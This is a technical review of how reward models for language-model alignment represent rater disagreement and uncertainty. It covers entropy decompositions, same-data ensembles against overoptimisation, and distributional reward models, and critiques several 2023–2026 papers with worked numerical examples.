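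The same uncertainty affects evaluation. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing varied preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note that the human distribution a model is supposed to match is itself an estimate. Dividing raters into finer groups leaves fewer votes for each estimate.

### The entropy decomposition

Researchers often try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble. Let p₁, …, p_M be the probabilities that the M members assign to a rater preferring A. The entropy of a probability p,

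H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the standard decomposition:

H(average of the p_m) = average of the H(p_m) + I

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members counts as aleatoric, because it would remain even if one knew which member was right. The remainder, I, counts as epistemic. It is the mutual information between the vote and the choice of member, and is zero when all the members agree. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), one of the works that established this approach, used it partly to decide which new data to collect.

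The following ensembles all predict 50% on average.

| Predictions of the members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member predicts 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Half predict 0%, half predict 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The formula assumes there is one true probability, which each member estimates. The bottom row then describes ignorance, because the true probability cannot be both 0% and 100%. At least half of the members are badly wrong, and more votes would show which ones.

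Now suppose that each member represents a real viewpoint, as in ensembles matched to the split of rater votes. Half of the population always prefers B and half always prefers A, and every member is right about the people it represents, so more votes would not change the predictions. These predictions are the same as before, so the formula still gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty and no aleatoric uncertainty. A developer who followed it would keep collecting votes on a question whose answer is already known, or would average the viewpoints as if the differences between them were errors.

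An ensemble of models fitted to the same pooled votes behaves differently, because all its members are trained to predict the same vote share. With enough data on an evenly divided population, each member should predict 50%, as in the top row. The uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, but a population in which everyone wavers would produce the same row. Whether value disagreement appears as aleatoric or epistemic therefore depends on what the members represent, which the formula does not include.

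Wimmer and colleagues also object that, even when there is one true probability, the formula doesn't give the highest epistemic uncertainty to complete ignorance. Complete ignorance is usually represented by an even spread from 0% to 100%, so that spread should score highest. The formula gives it 0.28 bits, but gives 1 bit to an ensemble split evenly between 0% and 100%, which rules out every probability in between.

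A single reward model has no spread between members. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that treating one trained model as an ensemble sets the epistemic term to zero. All remaining uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

The distinction matters when developers use the epistemic term to decide which labels to pay for. *AERO* (2026), a method for training reward models during reinforcement learning, uses disagreement between several reward heads (small output networks on a shared model) to choose which comparisons to send out for more feedback. This makes sense if the heads all estimate the same thing, but estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be unreliable on subjective tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found that, in emotion labelling, choosing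 new examples by mutual information performed very badly, while choosing them by total entropy or at random gave stable results.

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared both with human disagreement about the emotions in photographs of faces, and found rank correlations of 0.657 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.586 for the epistemic one. If the epistemic estimate measured only missing knowledge, we would expect its correlation with disagreement to be much lower.

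### Training separate heads

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, attribute this overlap to calculating both estimates from the same predictions. They cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78. They instead use a language model with fixed parameters to turn each text into a list of numbers. Two heads then use different parts of that information. The aleatoric head learns to predict the entropy of the raters' labels, and the epistemic head learns to predict the size of the main model's error. Since the heads share no trainable parameters and each has its own loss, training one does not alter the other. In their tests, the correlation between the heads' outputs fell to about zero.

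The authors acknowledge that low correlation does not make either output correct, so they also test each head against what it should measure. The small-sample problem also affects the aleatoric head. With four votes per pair, the entropy of the observed votes averages 0.78 bits when the population is evenly divided, compared with a true value of 1. For an 80/20 population, the average is 0.51 and the true value is 0.72. A head trained on such targets would systematically underestimate disagreement unless the developer corrected for the number of votes.

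*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on text classification. Instead of a single probability, the model outputs a credal set, which here is the range from the lowest to the highest prediction of five heads (say, 0.6 to 0.8). A separate head predicts rater disagreement. On restaurant reviews, that head's output had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the share of raters who answered "unknown", against 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. On a dataset of emotions, the figures were only 0.18 and 0.11. Some advantage is unsurprising, because the head trains directly on rater disagreement.

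*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies the idea to preference data, also using a credal model with separate heads. One head learns the population's average preference, and the other learns a stand-in for how widely preferences vary. On synthetic data with known answers, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than a baseline did, and it did no worse on aleatoric uncertainty. On a subset of HelpSteer3 where raters disagreed, its epistemic and aleatoric estimates were less correlated than the baseline's.

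The paper proposes a rule for deciding whether to collect more raters' judgements of an item or keep the disagreement as it stands. In a simulation with held-out raters, the rule's decisions went in the predicted direction.

This evidence is preliminary. The abstract describes the simulation as preliminary and the routing rule as a candidate, and it gives no effect sizes. Only the synthetic test compares the estimates with a known truth. The HelpSteer3 result shows that the two outputs differ, which would also be true if one were random noise.

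The model is also meant to separate value disagreement from a lack of data, but this distinction leaves out rater error. If each rater votes once, careless votes widen the spread of preferences just as real differences do, and the proof by Saravanan and colleagues implies that no choice of heads can separate the two using the votes alone. A rule that preserves the spread would also preserve the mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat votes on a small calibration subset, so that a developer can estimate how much of the spread is error without collecting every vote twice.

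## Ensembles trained on the same pooled data

A single reward model gives similar gaps on agreed and contested pairs, so the gaps are a poor measure of rater disagreement. A same-data ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same pooled judgements, which differ only in random seed, data sample or starting point. Its members' scores often differ, sometimes widely. Every member estimates the pooled vote, so these differences mostly reflect how precisely the data determine that estimate, rather than how much the raters disagreed.

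### How the members come to differ

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built the simplest version. They trained five reward models with identical data and settings but different random seeds. The seed set the initial weights of the output layer that produces the score, and the order in which each model saw the data. They gave every member the full dataset because reward models trained on less data make worse predictions, though some developers also draw a separate random sample for each member.

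Eisenstein and colleagues introduced differences much earlier in training. They pretrained the T5 language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. They could then compare ensembles whose members all came from one pretrained model with ensembles whose members each came from a different one.

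Training complete copies takes a lot of compute, so later designs share one language model and vary a small part of it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches three linear output heads to a single model. Other designs give each ensemble member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that modifies the shared model's layers.

### Combining the scores

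Let R₁, …, R_k be the members' scores for one response and R̄ their mean. Coste and colleagues compare three ways of turning them into a single reward:

- the mean, R̄ = (1/k) Σ R_i
- the minimum, min R_i
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R̄)²

Suppose five members score response A at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.8, and all five score response B at 1.3. A ranks higher by the mean, 1.6 to 1.3, because of one very high score, but B ranks higher by the minimum, 1.3 to 0.9. B also ranks higher if λ times the variance is subtracted from the mean. The variance of A's scores is 1.22, so with λ = 0.5, the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests, A gets 0.99 and B stays at 1.3.

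The minimum and the variance are meaningful only if the members' scores have a common zero, but training may leave a different constant in each member's scores. Suppose one member scores response A at 2 and response B at 1, while another scores A at 11 and B at 12. They rank the responses in opposite orders by the same margin, yet the minimum is 2 for A and 1 for B, which matches the first member's scores because its zero is lower. If each member's scores for the pair are shifted to average zero, A and B have the same minimum. Their means are equal with or without the shift, because a constant moves the scores of all responses to a prompt equally.

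Without a loss term that fixes the constant, the standard deviation between members can be large even when they agree on every reward gap. Eisenstein and colleagues solve this problem by adding such a term. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same term and notes that developers often overlook it.

### Why the spread vanishes

For the pair on which 60% of raters prefer A, the vote-share loss has a single minimum, at a reward gap of 0.41, regardless of the seed or starting point. If training runs to completion, members that start with gaps of −3 and +3 both end at 0.41. Five members then give identical gaps, so the variance between them is zero even though the raters are divided 60/40.

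The members' fitted gaps differ slightly if each trains on its own random sample of the votes. For samples of n votes, their standard deviation is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the vote share.

| Division of raters | Gap with unlimited votes | Standard deviation, 100 votes | Standard deviation, 10,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 60/40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

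Collecting a hundred times as many votes cuts the spread to a tenth, however divided the raters are. The spread also ranks the populations incorrectly. It is largest for the most united population (90/10), because a near-unanimous vote leaves the exact size of a large gap uncertain. Measuring the spread in predicted probabilities instead reverses that order (0.05 for the 50/50 population and 0.03 for the 90/10 one, at 100 votes), but this spread also shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate.

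*RewardUQ* makes explicit that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward function as fixed and each vote as a random draw whose probability depends on the reward gap. All variation in votes therefore comes from the draw, and any uncertainty left in the reward is purely epistemic. This is also why the entropy decomposition counts the uncertainty as aleatoric when the members of an ensemble trained on the same data all predict 50%. The ensemble represents the 60/40 split through its average reward gap, just as a single reward model would, so it also cannot distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones.

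In use, a reward model has to score text that was not in its training data, and ensemble members can disagree on that text however many votes each training pair received. More data of the same kind may not reduce this disagreement much if the new text is very different from the training text. The spread in their scores still measures ignorance of how the pooled raters would judge unfamiliar responses.

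The calculation does not hold for majority labels, but the spread between members is still not a reliable measure of rater disagreement. No finite reward gap minimizes the loss on these labels, so each member's gap depends on when training stops. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) warns that an ensemble's variance is useful only if it tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and that reducing preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 to the same label makes this less likely. The paper attributes the problem to the Bradley-Terry loss and recommends the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the target. The hard label seems the more likely cause, since the Bradley-Terry loss keeps 0.51 and 0.99 distinct when the targets are vote shares.

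### When members keep disagreeing

Reward models trained on the same small dataset can still score a response very differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward heads on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. Across four sets of test prompts, the average variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 4. This is a standard deviation of about 2, while a pair that raters split 60/40 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. The reward gaps between responses also varied substantially across heads, so the heads did not differ only by a constant.

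Banerjee and colleagues attribute the spread to limited data and the randomness of training, but in this design randomness may account for most of it. The heads are linear and use the same fixed features from one language model, so they all minimise the same convex loss. As long as the data contain enough conflicting choices for a best fit to exist, heads trained to completion would agree on the reward gaps between responses. Much of the spread therefore probably reflects where each head started and when its training stopped.

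Some designs deliberately keep ensemble members different. *RewardUQ* trains an ensemble of small networks with a loss term that pulls each member's parameters towards their random starting values. The rest of the loss is an average over the data, so the pull doesn't weaken as the dataset grows, and some spread between members can remain however large it gets. The amount of spread depends on the random starting values and on the weight the developer gives the term. The best weight ranged from 0 to 1 across base models.

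Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of their training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, and their result is the hardest to reconcile with the vanishing-spread argument. The variance between ensemble members started much higher than with clean labels, so spread can increase with conflicting votes when data are limited. But the labels were reversed at random across all kinds of pairs. The result shows that a noisy dataset produces a less certain ensemble, but it gives no reason to think that the spread could identify the pairs on which raters hold different values.

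Training each member on a different random portion of one pool changes little, because every portion comes from the same population and every member still converges toward a gap of 0.41. But if the portions come from different sources, such as comparisons of helpfulness for one member and comparisons of harmlessness for another, the members will converge toward different gaps, and more data will make the difference clearer.

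Members trained on different raters' labels also keep their spread. Suppose ten members each learn from one rater, and six raters always prefer A while four always prefer B. With more data, the reward gap between A and B grows in A's favour for six members and in B's favour for four, so the spread widens. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) tested one model per rater on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of social media posts labelled for hate speech. The majority vote of these models matched the human majority less well than a single model did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 53.5 against 57.3. Many raters had labelled too few posts to train a good model. But the methods that modelled raters individually tracked human disagreement better.

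*Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) included a similar design for judging argument quality, with a separate language model for each of five raters. Its results do not extend to raters missing from the training data. Such an ensemble would reproduce a rater's habitual mistakes along with their values, and the paper suggests checking whether raters agree with their own earlier answers. Training this kind of ensemble also requires knowing which rater gave each label, and pooling removes that information.

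### Limiting reward hacking

Same-data ensembles are instead meant to stop a policy from exploiting errors in its reward model. If one member overrates a strange response and the others don't, combining their scores cautiously reduces the policy's incentive to produce it.

Coste and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater, a 7-billion-parameter reward model they called the gold model. It supplied the preference labels and scored the final policies. The ensembles consisted of much smaller models trained on those labels. This let the researchers detect overoptimisation, where the policy's score from the small models keeps rising while its score from the gold model falls.

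In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over single models by about 30% when the labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Taking the minimum reward across members or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also required a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) to prevent overoptimisation. A single reward model required β = 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. The gains mostly levelled off at four or five members.

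With noisy labels, the variance between members also grew during training, by about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty. A policy that maximises the mean can drift towards responses that one member overrates, and the penalty discourages this.

This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors, at least in a simulation. It is not evidence about whether they preserve disagreement, because every label came from one gold model, with or without random mistakes. Recovering a single underlying reward is ideal in that setting, so a method that does this would look just as successful even if it would erase every minority view when applied to a real population.

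Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, mean accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Ensemble members that shared a pretrained model were more alike and tended to overrate the same outputs.

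Varying the pretraining therefore gave better ensembles. On the summarisation task, the largest models with mean scoring achieved the following win rates over the starting policy in best-of-n selection:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

A larger reward model trained on the same data scored these results, so the scores could overstate the ensembles' performance. But a separate language model that was not trained on the preference data also rated ensembles above single models.

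However, all members of an ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Training on summary preferences doubled the length of summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed numbers. The ensembles did not prevent any of this because every member gave these outputs high scores.

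The ensemble members had extrapolated in the same wrong direction on responses far from those that raters had judged. So a small spread in their scores doesn't prove that the ensemble predicts raters' votes correctly. The spread isn't designed to measure differences of opinion among raters, and it captures only part of the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

Banerjee and colleagues use the variance σ² to control how far the policy may move on each response. The ideal policy for their objective is

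π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(R̄(x, y)/(βσ²(x, y)))

A larger variance brings the exponential factor closer to 1, so the response stays closer to its starting probability. This is sensible when the variance measures unreliable scores. But the same paper applies the method to predicted human disagreement. It prompts language models to imagine a diverse population, give a range of scores for a text, and widen the range where people would disagree strongly. The training algorithm doesn't distinguish contested responses from poorly understood ones, so it keeps the policy close to its starting point in both cases. Whether this helps a minority depends on which responses the starting policy already favored.

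### Calibration without individual vote shares

*RewardUQ* is the broadest of these comparisons. It tests an ensemble of 20 small networks on a fixed language model, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, and two methods that don't require training several members. The first, dropout, runs a single network 20 times, switching off random parts each time, and treats the results as an ensemble. The second, a Bayesian linear head, uses a formula to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each reward, based on how much relevant training data there was.

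Each method outputs a reward with upper and lower bounds, which give bounds on the predicted vote. If the reward gap is 0.41 and each reward has bounds of ±0.4, the gap could be anything from −0.39 to 1.21. The predicted share for A is then 60%, with a range of 40% to 77%.

The experiments used three preference datasets, with between 62,000 and 273,000 training pairs, and base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* measures two kinds of calibration error on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Expected calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and how often the predictions were right. Expected bound calibration error measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. For the two base models examined most closely, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the bound error was below 0.01. Across all settings,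 they typically stayed below 0.10 and 0.04, although the bound error of the small-network ensemble rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter model.

No method scored best in every setting on a metric that combines accuracy with justified confidence. The Bayesian head led in most settings but lost to the small-network ensemble on one dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Both the Bayesian head and the small-network ensemble did much better on a model already trained as a reward model than on a general one.

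A reward model can be well calibrated in this sense without having learned how raters divide on each pair. RewardBench has one preferred response per pair. If a reward model assigns a 60% probability to one response in each of ten pairs, and that response is the preferred one in six of them, the model is perfectly calibrated at that level, even if raters would be unanimous on all ten. The 60% could reflect uncertainty about which response the raters would unanimously prefer. Testing whether the model's probabilities match the raters' split would require several votes on each pair.

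### URM and URME

If the spread between ensemble members measures epistemic uncertainty, another part of the model could represent variation in the judgements. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the two separately. Its reward model, URM, outputs a mean and a variance for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, and the paper treats the variance as aleatoric uncertainty. The ensemble version, URME, consists of three URMs with different seeds and uses the largest difference between their rewards to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

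The training loss decides whether URM's variance means anything. Lou and colleagues tried two. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean μ and standard deviation s that make the recorded scores most probable, so s has to match the variation in the data. The other loss draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the recorded score R. On average, that penalty is

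(μ − R)² + s²

The model can always reduce it by shrinking s, regardless of what the raters did, and s fell to around 0.01. Yet this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, against 91.7 for the maximum-likelihood version with the same base model. RewardBench measures how often a model chooses the right response, so a developer who selected a model by that score would pick the one whose variance had collapsed. Lou and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood version for their work on uncertainty.

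Even there, the two estimates don't separate cleanly. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with large random numbers to simulate unfamiliar inputs. The differences between URME's members grew, as intended, but so did the variance within each URM. Because a multiplication problem has one correct answer, the extra variance is hard to interpret as a difference in human preferences. The training data may be partly responsible. URM was trained on HelpSteer2, whose original release left out samples with high disagreement, and the loss compares each prediction with one recorded score per quality.

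Lou and colleagues used the uncertainty as a filter. In one experiment they kept only the less uncertain half of the training pairs, and in another they penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Both methods improved the policy's win rate according to a GPT-4 judge. But if the variance captured value disagreement, the same filter would remove contested responses from training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures rater disagreement more directly, by collecting several human scores for the same action. It uses the ensemble's spread only to estimate epistemic uncertainty. It then combines the two estimates into one adjusted score for each action, so the policy still doesn't receive them separately.

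An earlier ensemble was designed explicitly for diverse raters. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, give more weight to members that appear more confident about an input. Each member first converts the input into a probability distribution, and its confidence is the KL divergence K_i of that distribution from a fixed reference. The combined reward is

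r = Σ w_i · r_i, where w_i = exp(K_i)/Σ exp(K_j)

If two members have divergences of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. When they score a response at +1 and −1, its combined reward is 0.46, which doesn't show that they disagreed.

The raters in the experiments were 100 computer programs that compared the movements of simulated robots. All judged by the same true reward, with varying amounts of randomness, short-sightedness and error. Xue and colleagues aimed to match the performance of a policy trained by a perfect judge, and their method outperformed a standard algorithm given the same unreliable comparisons. The raters were "diverse" only in how they were unreliable, so the ensemble had no competing values to preserve.

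## Reward models that predict a distribution of scores

A distributional reward model directly predicts a distribution of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend the spread in their version, distributional preference learning, to show how a response's utility varies with hidden context. It should therefore stay wide for a contested response even with unlimited data, whereas the spread of an ensemble trained on pooled votes shrinks toward zero as votes accumulate.

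The designs differ in the shapes of distribution they can predict and in the labels they learn from, and the labels matter more. Unlike a comparison, which records only which response the rater preferred, a rating records how good the rater found each one.

### Mean and variance

The simplest design gives each response a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, and treats a rater's score as a random draw from the normal curve with those values. If the draws for two responses are independent, then

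P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice.

If responses A and B have mean scores of 1 and 0, and both standard deviations are 1, then 76% of raters should prefer A. Raising B's standard deviation, s_B, to 3 lowers the figure to 62% without changing the means. In a Bradley-Terry model, the same drop would require a smaller reward gap.

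With enough comparisons, votes can show which responses have a wide spread of scores. A response that some raters love and others hate will fairly often beat strong responses and lose to weak ones, while a bland response loses to strong responses and beats weak ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which the top fifth of responses were worth either double or nothing, depending on the rater, and their models gave those responses high variance.

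However, many real datasets have only two responses per prompt. The variances affect the votes on such a pair only through their sum, s_A² + s_B², so variances of 1 and 9 fit the votes exactly as well as 5 and 5. Any information about which response has the larger variance has to come from what the network learned on other prompts.

A normal curve also has a single peak. If half the raters score a response 0 and half score it 1, the best-fitting curve peaks at 0.5, a score that nobody gave.

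### Measuring hidden context with r²

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the predicted variances to estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset:

r² = Var(μ)/(Var(μ) + average of s²)

Var(μ) measures how much the mean scores differ between responses, and the average of s² measures how much scores vary for the same response. When r² is near 1, the text accounts for almost all the variation. In the model, the remainder, 1 − r², is the share due to hidden context.

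Two kinds of reward model were trained on the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, first on each part separately and then on both combined. One kind predicted a mean and variance, and the other predicted probabilities for a fixed list of scores.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
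| Both merged | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging the data lowered r² in both designs, although neither model was given the criterion the raters had used. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because an r² of 0.53 comes from the merged data in one column and from a single criterion in the other. The measure also depends on which responses are in the data. Adding some terrible answers would raise Var(μ), and therefore r², even if raters disagreed as much as before. The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, which is probably easier to detect than a difference in values between raters who follow the same instructions.

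### Categories

The fixed-score design outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The chance that response A beats response B is the total probability of all score pairs in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The distribution can have several peaks, but it cannot represent differences smaller than the spacing or scores outside the range.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also predicts a distribution of scores, using a language model's probabilities for the numerals 1 to 9. The prompt asks for a rating, and the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response gets the strictly higher score. The paper argues that the model can capture disagreement between annotators because the distribution can have several peaks.

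Comparisons do not determine where those peaks fall. If 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, the loss reaches its minimum when A always scores 5 and B scores 1 with probability 0.6 and 9 with probability 0.4. It reaches the same minimum when B always scores 5 and A scores 9 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The loss therefore does not distinguish a model that treats B as the divisive response from one that treats A as divisive.

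The paper's experiments do not test the claim about disagreement. The training data has one preferred response per pair, and the evaluations measure accuracy, calibration and absolute quality. The design does well on accuracy, since replacing its loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks.

An optional step uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to push probability towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. This cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2% and made the scores more meaningful as absolute grades. It could hide disagreement about a contested response, because a single "good" label pushes probability away from the low scores that a dissenting minority would give.

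Training on individual ratings avoids the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues trained a five-category model on the separate scores that HelpSteer2's raters gave each response. If two raters give a response 5 and two give it 1, the target distribution assigns a probability of one half to each of those scores, and the loss penalises any other prediction.

### Quantiles

Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes a distribution by its quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the score that 90% of the distribution falls below. The model predicts 19 of them, from 0.05 to 0.95, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. For quantile τ, a prediction q and a recorded score y, the loss is

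τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

At τ = 0.9, guessing too low is penalized nine times as heavily as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is near the top of the scores. Suppose 60% of the scores for a response are 1 and 40% are 0. The average loss then has slope 0.4 − τ between those two values, so the best prediction is 0 for every τ below 0.4 and 1 for every τ above it, and the predicted distribution keeps both groups of raters.

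Dorka fits each quantile separately, so the predicted quantiles can cross. For example, the predicted 0.6 quantile can be lower than the 0.5 quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. Wang and colleagues raise this objection and add that the estimates in the tails are unstable.

The model loses more information when it combines the attributes. A gating network weights each attribute based on the prompt. Dorka describes the result as a mixture of the attribute distributions, but the formula averages their quantiles. Suppose a response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, with no spread in either score, and the two weights are equal. A mixture would put half the probability at 1 and half at 0, but averaging the quantiles puts all of it at 0.5. The combined distribution therefore doesn't show the conflict between the two criteria, which it was meant to capture.

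The quantile model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, while ArmoRM, which uses the same base model but predicts a single value per attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that the quantile model handles conflicting annotations better. However, the spread in the training scores came mostly from similar-looking responses that had received different scores, not from conflicting ratings of the same response. Dorka leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work.

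### Diffusion sampling

Wang and colleagues avoid choosing a shape in advance. Their Diffusion Reward Model (DRM) borrows its method from image generators, which learn to turn random noise into pictures. Here the noise turns into a score. A language model with fixed parameters first converts the prompt and response into a vector h. During training, the algorithm mixes a recorded score r₀ with random noise ε,

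r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t runs from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any score). A small network predicts ε from r_t, h and the noise level t, and the loss is its squared error. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. Each run yields one possible score, and 32 runs give a picture of the distribution, which can have any number of peaks.

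By default, the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the text and once without it, and multiplies the difference by seven. Image generators use this technique, called guidance, to follow a prompt more closely. The samples no longer follow the distribution that the network fitted, because guidance exaggerates whatever sets a response apart from the average one.

DRM can also train on comparisons by giving the preferred response in every pair an artificial target score of 0.5 and the other −0.5, and adding a Bradley-Terry term to the loss. If raters split evenly and each vote enters separately, half of each response's targets are 0.5 and half are −0.5. Indifferent raters who pick at random would produce the same two peaks as raters who disagree.

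### Detecting strongly contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models that could not distinguish strongly contested pairs from the rest, and they also tested whether distributional models do better. Their mean-and-variance model uses more of each rater's answer than the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues. It treats a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. They train the model so that its predicted probability of each answer matches the share of raters who gave it.

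The model also drops the assumption that a rater's two scores are independent. The variance of their difference becomes

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B

where ρ is the share of raters who reported a tie, multiplied by a constant that the researchers tuned. They use ρ only in training.

Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how contested they are using |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), which is low when the means are close and the spreads are wide. They tune λ on separate data. For the category model, they multiply the predicted probability of a 1 by that of a 5. The table gives the AUROC for detecting strongly contested pairs and how often each model picked the response that raters preferred.

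| Model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, strength of preference | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categories, individual ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

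Detection improved with almost no loss of accuracy, but it is still weak. An AUROC of 0.648 means the model ranks a random contested pair above a random other pair 65% of the time. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly contested. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in both groups, a threshold that catches half of the contested pairs also flags 30% of the others, and only 23% of the flagged pairs are contested. For MultiPref, where 11% of pairs are strongly contested, the same calculation shows that 15% of the flagged pairs are contested.

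Each test set has fewer than a hundred strongly contested pairs, so every AUROC also has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 or 0.08. The AUROC of 0.582 is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the category model's lead over it could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement probably comes from the labels. The winners-only model was trained on the same kind of votes as the Bradley-Terry models. It detected contested pairs only slightly better than chance, and its accuracy also fell close to chance.

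A detector that is weak overall can still be useful for the prompts it ranks highest. Zhang and colleagues ran the category model on WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades answers to real users' prompts, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. For 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and eight were underspecified. They did not read a random 50 for comparison.

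### Why votes do not fix the variance

Doubling every mean and every standard deviation in a mean-and-variance model leaves the fraction (μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²) unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all means and standard deviations by any positive constant, or adding a constant to all the means, leaves every predicted vote unchanged. A standard deviation of 2 from a model trained on votes alone therefore has no meaning by itself. In a Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all the scores also leaves the predictions unchanged, but rescaling the scores does not, because the noise has a fixed size.

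The votes leave more than a single constant undetermined. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own scale and zero, and the model would fit the votes equally well. A developer therefore can't use the predicted variances to tell whether raters divide more over advice on disciplining a child than over a recipe for refried beans, since doubling the scale for one prompt could reverse the answer. The network's shared parameters discourage large differences between prompts, but this results from the network's structure and isn't evidence about the raters. r² requires the same caution. Doubling the scale for every prompt multiplies its numerator and denominator by four, which cancels out, but changes that differ between prompts do not cancel.

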